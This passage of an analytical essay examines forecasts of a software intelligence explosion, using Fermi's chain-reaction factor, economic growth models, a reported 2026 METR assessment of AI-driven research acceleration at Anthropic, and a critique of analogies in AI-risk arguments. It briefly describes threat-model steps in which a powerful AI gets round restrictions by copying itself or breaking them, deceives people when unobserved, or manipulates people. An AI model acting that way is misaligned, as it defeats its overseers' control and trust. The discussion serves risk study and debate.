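Physicists call this number the multiplication factor, k. It is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. One neutron leads to k neutrons, then k², then k³. If k is below 1, the total over all generations is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

A 2 per cent change in k can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. At k = 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in all before the chain dies out. At k = 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations and continues to grow.

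But k doesn't determine how long a generation lasts. In a graphite pile, most neutrons cause another fission within about a thousandth of a second, but around 0.65 per cent emerge seconds later, from the decay of fission fragments. Fermi's k exceeded 1 by much less than 0.0065, so his chain reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons emerged, and it took about two minutes to double. If every neutron had emerged immediately, a pile with the same k would have doubled in roughly a second, too fast for anyone to push in the control rods by hand.

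Fermi could also measure k before the reaction became self-sustaining. If physicists put a neutron source inside an unfinished pile, each source neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, so a counter registers ten times the source's own output when k is 0.9 and fifty times when k is 0.98. The team counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and plotted the reciprocal of the count, which falls to zero as k approaches 1. They extended the line to predict which layer would make the pile critical, and the pile became critical at about the 57th layer, as they expected. A test pile in 1941 had implied that k would be only 0.87 even in an infinitely large pile, so they knew they needed purer materials.

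### What could play the part of k?

Nobody can count improvements to AI the way Fermi counted neutrons. A new training method might be one improvement or a hundred small ones, and the value of k, the average number of further improvements each one leads to, would depend on that choice. A chain reaction also doesn't enlarge the pile, so k changes only when people add layers or move the control rods, or when the pile heats up. But a better AI can do a larger share of the research, so self-improvement would itself change k, and a low value today would be little assurance that k will stay low.

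Economists have a model of research, called semi-endogenous growth, that doesn't require counting improvements. It assumes that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, derive their simulations of AI progress from this model.

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given set of chips. Software that is twice as good does the same tasks with half the computing. Let R be cumulative research input, which is all the research effort so far. The model says that each doubling of R brings r doublings of A:

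A = R^r

(in suitable units). This formula already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because each doubling of R takes twice as much research as the one before.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to A:

dR/dt = cA = cR^r

where c is a constant. The time R takes to double is then proportional to R/R^r, or R^(1 − r), so each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. The next doubling needs twice as much research, but there are 2^r times as many researchers to do it. If r is above 1, the workforce has more than doubled and the work takes less time. If r is below 1, the workforce hasn't kept up and the work takes longer.

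The table gives the number of months that each doubling of software quality would take, if the first took a year.

| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 39 | 174 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings take only about nine years in total, at which point the equation gives infinitely good software. The equation must fail before then, so modellers have to add an upper limit, as Harris did for fitness in his model of self-designing AIs.

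Another difference is that a subcritical chain reaction (k below 1) dies out, whereas software with r below 1, such as 0.7, keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from past research that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Like Davidson and Houlden, they rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, who compared growth in research effort with growth in efficiency in several areas of software. For computer vision, r was about 1.4, meaning that each time research input doubled, the computing needed for a given accuracy halved about 1.4 times. For the chess program Stockfish, r was about 0.8.

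Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling of software quality would take nearly three times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it would take about 40 per cent less time. They give fully automated research about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years. These forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over. If research immediately became several times faster, several years of progress might arrive early even with r below 1, before the slowdown took effect.

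The range is wide because the data are poor. Researchers are hard to count, since many people contribute to a field without working in it full time. The researchers in these studies also had better computers every year, so some of the progress attributed to extra people probably came from extra computing, which would make the true r lower. On the other hand, the estimates mostly measure how efficiently software does an old task, so they leave out improvements that let it do something new. All the estimates come from human research, and nobody knows whether r would be the same for a workforce of AI systems or for ideas that are still undiscovered.

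### Could a shortage of chips break the loop?

In the growth model, labour is the only input to research, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson consider two ways this could slow the loop.

Training a new system from scratch takes months. This delay is somewhat like Fermi's delayed neutrons, because it limits the pace without changing r. But more efficient algorithms might shorten training runs. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so AI progress could keep accelerating.

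The cost of experiments is a bigger problem for the model. Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with the formula

research = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ says how easily one can replace the other. Suppose both start at 1, and AI then makes labour unlimited while the number of chips stays the same. If ρ is −1, research can never go more than 2 times as fast as at the start. If ρ is −0.25, the ceiling is 16 times. If ρ is zero or more, there is no ceiling. Near a ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, so research is no longer proportional to A and growth slows even if r is above 1.

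Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour could replace computing easily. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest current models, labour could hardly replace computing at all. The same data therefore support either side. The dispute depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones, and they cannot answer that question about AI with nuclear physics or economics.

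Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This reply also depends on whether small experiments are informative. If they are, a fixed set of chips can run more of them every year. If only experiments at the largest scale are informative, the experiments grow along with the models, and the saving in compute may disappear.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two more feedback loops, in which AI improves chip technology or helps produce more chips. Either could relieve a shortage of computing power, though chip factories take time to build.

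Human researchers can also be a bottleneck. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* takes up an argument by Tom Cunningham that AI systems could do research on their own and still run into diminishing returns. A company would then do best to spend money on AI agents first and on people afterwards. This would change only when people had nothing left to add, which many predictions of an explosion assume has already happened. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI could speed it up more.

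### Objections to the model and to the word

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the growth assumptions behind the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, its leading philosophical defenders, haven't done enough to justify it. Chalmers, for example, assumed that a more intelligent system is at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that this may stop being true after a few steps, and that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence.

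One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But r can be high even when research productivity falls this much. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5.

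Thorstad also argues that better hardware has brought disappointing gains in performance. In games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady improvement. Someone who accepts the growth model can answer that if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the row for 1.2, the tenth doubling might add no more playing strength than the first, but it would take four months instead of twelve, so improvement would still accelerate. It might not amount to "orders of magnitude" of intelligence, though, and that phrase has no clear meaning, since nobody has a scale on which one mind is a thousand times as intelligent as another.

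His remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. Growth can accelerate at first despite a limit, but the limit determines how far it can go, which is what the hypothesis he criticises is about. Here the defenders have the harder task, because they need r to stay above 1 through many doublings. An estimate between 0.4 and 3.6 can't show that it will, though it is enough to make the possibility worth taking seriously.

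Other critics object mainly to the word "explosion". A bomb goes off in an instant, uses up its fuel and destroys whatever is nearby, and a decade of accelerating software progress need not do any of these things. That is a good reason to avoid the word, but it doesn't show that the equations are wrong. Finding r above 1 also doesn't show that change will be sudden or harmful. For example, Fermi's pile was supercritical, its power doubled every two minutes, and he shut it down the same afternoon.

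### What the evidence from Anthropic shows

The best public evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns, but most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

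The doubling shows up in Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

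These figures may be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR also lists reasons they may be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently. Anthropic staff gave much larger estimates in informal polls, rating themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

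Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster".

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future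 models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

Requiring even greater acceleration is close to claiming that r is above 1. But Anthropic met this requirement with a forecast and, as Zinner notes, did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

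A single large improvement in AI tools can double the pace of software progress for a year without any feedback loop, so a doubled pace doesn't measure r either. Suppose that a company's cumulative research input has been doubling every year, and that new AI tools permanently raise its annual research effort to three times what it would otherwise have been. In the first year, cumulative input doubles twice, so software improves twice as fast as before. In the second year it improves only 1.3 times as fast as before the tools arrived, and in the third 1.1 times. These numbers are the same whether r is 0.7 or 2.

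Zinner (2026) points out in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that Anthropic's technical reports had described one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a one-time jump. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this explanation no longer holds because newer internal models continue the steeper trend. Those models are evidence against a single jump, but they don't rule out a series of boosts from better tools, each of which would fade if no more came.

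Estimating r requires knowing how much research input grew, including the work of AI systems, and separating the effect of better software from that of more chips. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period, even if it didn't grow faster. The loop in the model is also not yet closed. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts "closing the loop" at an unspecified future date in a timeline of the company's work.

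If we treat the doubled pace like Fermi's neutron count, with human researchers as the source, then 1/(1 − k) is 2 and k is only 0.5. Fermi could extend his line to the critical layer because he knew from physics how each layer would change the count, but nobody has such a theory for the next model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in the result.

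People can also slow the loop on purpose. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Such a pause doesn't change r, but it makes the benchmark record harder to interpret, because a slower year could mean that ideas were running out or that the company chose to wait. Researchers could tell the difference by recording research effort and computing power alongside the scores, and checking whether each doubling of software quality takes less research time than the one before.

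## Can borrowed concepts carry an argument about systems that do not exist yet?

Nobody can yet measure how quickly a workforce of AI systems doing AI research would improve AI, or directly test other predictions about superhuman AI. People who make these predictions have to reason indirectly, and they disagree about how much such reasoning is worth.

### The case for borrowing anyway

Defenders of borrowed concepts can argue that the alternatives are no better. Someone who refuses to compare future AI with animals, markets or chain reactions still has to expect something, usually that present trends will continue or that nothing very dramatic will happen. Those expectations also depend on a comparison with the recent past or with earlier technologies. A ban on analogies would therefore leave them in place without anyone having argued for them.

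Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story that shows what people lose by ignoring comparisons. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team on a course in decision-making for Israeli high schools. The team predicted that its proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, who had long experience with new curricula, to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up. The rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

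Nobody could have tested the team's project in advance, but its most experienced member knew of many similar projects to compare it with. There are no known examples of superhuman AI, friendly or hostile, so it has to be compared with things that are much less similar.

Defenders add that underestimating the danger would be a far worse mistake than overestimating it, because it could kill everyone rather than delay a useful technology. Like Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's precautionary appeal, this argument supports caution but is not evidence of danger.

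### When nothing corrects the mistake

Experiments exposed the errors in the fluid theory of heat and the drop model of the nucleus, so those errors did limited harm. The most serious objection to borrowing is that nobody can run experiments to expose a false analogy about superhuman AI, so people may go on believing it indefinitely.

Even when a check does come, it can come late. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials relied only on the example of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers later pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

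On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who has just heard of such a threat might reasonably estimate the chance of disaster at around 10 per cent. If closer study usually lowers this estimate, the threats that nobody can study will keep their high first estimates. But we would see the same pattern if the least understood threats really were the worst.

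Comforting analogies are as hard to test as alarming ones. If someone wrongly compares AI to a harmless machine, no experiment on a superhuman AI can correct the mistake before people build one. The lack of tests therefore favours neither side, but it limits what both can claim. An analogy can still be a reason to investigate a danger without showing that the danger is probable.

Researchers can test some steps in the argument for a forecast of extinction, such as the claim that training instils goals nobody intended, even though they can't test the forecast itself.

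### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, without saying whether it is true. They note that nobody should test it by experiment without already being confident that it is false, and that even indirect tests usually require building powerful AI. So they ask whether theory could replace the missing tests.

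They explain their approach with a story. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to get there first. Alice and Bob agree to use a model to decide who is right. A realistic model might need calculus, which perhaps nobody in their world has invented.

A much cruder model will do if they only want to evaluate Bob's argument, but it must include everything the argument is about. It has to represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, allow the Moon to move, and give the flight time. If the Moon stands still in the model, Alice and Bob can't use it to test his objection, however precise its other figures are. Even a model that meets all three conditions may be inadequate. For example, if it leaves out the Moon's diameter, it can't show whether the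 Moon will have moved far enough for the rocket to miss.

Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for a common argument that AI could cause extinction.

| Step in the argument | What a model must include | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that aren't basic units of the model | A world with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
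| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart | Surroundings that an agent can change or dismantle | An online conference venue with inert scenery |
| Enough disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that stands for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI can get round restrictions | At least one means of doing so, such as using other agents, copying itself, breaking the restriction or surprising its designers | A model of the Earth built in the game Minecraft |

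Whoever picks the model must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of chess, but not of a war between two medieval kingdoms. This condition is weaker than Humphreys's requirement that a model's assumptions be true in the new field, but it still excludes a model chosen only because it makes a good metaphor.

A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out the best strategy for each goal. They can't do this for the real world, although it meets all the other conditions. They can usually do it for simple toy worlds, but these tend not to meet the other conditions. Each of those conditions makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

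By this standard, we can't evaluate the whole argument with Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem, because its states needn't represent people, or with the experiments on overoptimised reward models, because their worst outcome is a bad answer. Both can still bear on a single step. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. That seems the best approach, though they would still have to show that the steps all hold in the same system. Even a complete proof wouldn't be a forecast, because the hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice.

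### Chimpanzees or golden retrievers?

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, objects to using comparisons in place of specific, credible models. He collected examples of writers and researchers likening AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus, an unseen actress playing a part, and a creature that comes through a portal. He thinks these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, yet give readers the impression that someone has such a model.

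Barnett's main charge is that people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison between AI developers and people who raise a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off their faces as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee comparison is enough to show that an AI could conceivably turn on its makers. But if it is meant to show that this is plausible, Barnett sees no strong reason to prefer the chimpanzee to the dog.

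One reader replied that the retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, which is much more like breeding dogs than taking an ape from the wild. Counting species won't settle this, because the success rate is tiny among all species on Earth but probably much higher among those that people seriously tried to domesticate. The important question is whether training shapes an AI's motives or only its behaviour while somebody is watching, and facts about dogs or chimpanzees can't answer it.

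Another reader thought critics should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make, not by the thing it mentions. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaken string, although the two are very different. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects an analogy just because the things compared are different, but Barnett objects to analogies that have no specific point, or that people take to prove more than they do.

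Critics also accused Barnett of using an analogy himself. He had written that AI systems will be "born directly into our society", which made one reader think of children. Barnett answered that he had offered the passage as a description of what he expected, not as an argument. The exchange supports the defenders' view that analogies are very hard to avoid, but that difficulty doesn't make analogies better evidence.

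### Reassuring comparisons

Sceptics' analogies need the same scrutiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a claim by Blake Richards and others that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen. The critical flaw in this comparison is that people will always need oxygen, but an AI would need human workers only until machines could run the power stations and chip factories. Richards and his co-authors reply that a fully automated economy is a long way off, which leaves time to intervene. That may be right, but the reassurance then comes from a forecast about automation, not from the comparison with plants.

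Swoboda and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could stop depending on people sooner, for example by making money on financial markets and manipulating people. They infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than humans at almost everything. The definition can't show that such a system will ever exist, or that it would have those abilities while it still depended on people.

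Other sceptics treat AI as an ordinary tool. Cotra objects to comparisons with Google Maps because people decided what Google Maps should do and then wrote its code, whereas developers train AI systems without choosing their inner workings. This difference matters if the sceptic concludes that AI will do only what its makers planned, but it has no bearing on whether people should be legally responsible for what AI does.

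The case for AI as an ordinary technology can be stronger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new technology, a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with electricity. Researchers can check this by measuring how quickly companies adopt AI. But slow adoption wouldn't show that a very capable system inside one company is safe.

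*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' reasoning about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Some of that reasoning also draws on the history of technology. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, argued that humanity gets no second chance after an existential disaster. Yampolskiy's objection is a good one because somebody survived to develop the countermeasure in every case LeCun could cite, so those cases aren't evidence of what happens when the first failure is fatal.

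Yampolskiy's own analogy is no better. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which other writers have used to cast doubt on superintelligence itself. No known law rules out a controllable AI in the way that physics rules out perpetual motion, so his argument depends on his other premises, such as the claim that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Those premises suggest that nobody can guarantee safety, which is a much weaker claim than saying that disaster is likely.

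Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of the podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk. On average, 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements were about causes and 26 per cent about forecasts, compared with 19 per cent about present facts. The guests of one podcast may not represent the wider debate. But if the pattern holds more widely, people arguing over whether AI is more like a chimpanzee or a tool would do better to argue directly about what causes an AI to behave well or badly.

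### How well do analogies forecast?

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies help experts predict the outcomes of conflicts. They gave experts descriptions of eight real disputes, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. For each dispute, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

Some experts used their judgement. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies. These experts described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity out of ten, and noted which possible outcome best matched what had happened in it. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar conflict as the forecast.

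| Basis of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

In 22 cases, experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. These predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the mechanical rule would have been right 45 per cent.

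The evidence is encouraging but limited. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random, and the 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports a later test in which structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. When Nikolopoulos and colleagues published the study in 2015, they reported larger improvements from group methods, with 22.3 per cent for the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing other people's, and 40.6 per cent when groups discussed the question.

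These accuracy figures don't apply to forecasts about AI, mainly because the experts knew of other strikes and takeovers, while nobody has direct experience of anything close to a superhuman AI. Even with familiar conflicts, the method was wrong more often than right.

A structured procedure can also be biased. Green and Armstrong later applied theirs to what they called the global warming alarm, which they compared with 26 earlier alarms. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who knew two of these well, reports in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) that Green and Armstrong classed the warning about radon gas in homes as wrong in direction, as if radon prevented cancer, although most experts think it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. He also doubted that such limited risks were comparable to climate change. One of his readers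 noticed that Green and Armstrong had rated none of the 26 warnings as accurate. Someone could similarly dismiss warnings about AI by listing false alarms about technology, or support them by listing warnings that were ignored.

### What metaphors do to readers

A comparison may affect what people believe even if it proves nothing. Nugen's *Darwin in the machine* examines how researchers use evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, which breeds solutions to problems by selection; Artificial Life, which imitates living things in software and machines; and the study of existential risk. Nugen analyses the biological words and ideas that researchers adapt, and finds narratives that present AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and sometimes as a new species under the same pressures as organisms. Nugen argues that such language can mislead the public about both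 AI and evolution. Experiments are needed to find out how readers respond, because an analysis of texts can show only how researchers write.

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky described crime as a "beast" or a "virus". In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments, added a version of the text without either metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which the metaphor did have an effect. The effect is probably real under some conditions, but it is too fragile to support a claim that a metaphor such as "explosion" determines what the public thinks about AI.

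Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested metaphors for AI in 2020. People talked to what they thought was a chatbot, though a hidden human wrote its replies. Those who had read a metaphor that suggested low competence, such as a toddler, rated it more highly afterwards than those who had expected an expert. The metaphor changed people's expectations, and they judged the same quality of conversation against them. Unlike these participants, readers of a forecast about superintelligence cannot try the system for themselves, so a metaphor might influence them more, but this experiment does not show that.

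### Making a comparison easier to check

Several of these writers recommend ways to make analogies more useful, the simplest of which is to write out the whole argument. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of arguing that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes because AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good. This argument works only if AI and cigarettes are similar in the relevant ways, and whoever makes it has to say what those are. People often leave such steps out. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise in the arguments for 76 per cent of the conclusions.

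Green and Armstrong's procedure also requires listing differences. Cigarettes have few benefits, for example, while AI may have many, which weakens the case for discouraging its use. It also helps to list several comparisons before choosing one, as it did for the experts who forecast conflicts. Governments regulate both cigarettes and medicines, but they require companies to test medicines before selling them. A writer who considers both comparisons has to decide which kind of regulation AI needs, and why.

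Barnett goes further and says that anyone who uses analogies to estimate a probability should look for all the relevant cases, not just the ones that suit the argument. That is good advice, but people can still disagree about which cases are relevant, as the example of domesticated species shows. Nugen recommends that AI researchers work with specialists from other disciplines, who are more likely to notice when someone has misused a concept from their field.

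The most valuable habit is to say in advance what evidence would count against the comparison. Someone who compares training an AI to breeding dogs could agree to drop the comparison if models that passed every honesty test regularly deceived people when there was no sign that anyone was checking. Someone who prefers the chimpanzee comparison could agree to drop it if good behaviour in training kept predicting good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as models became more capable.
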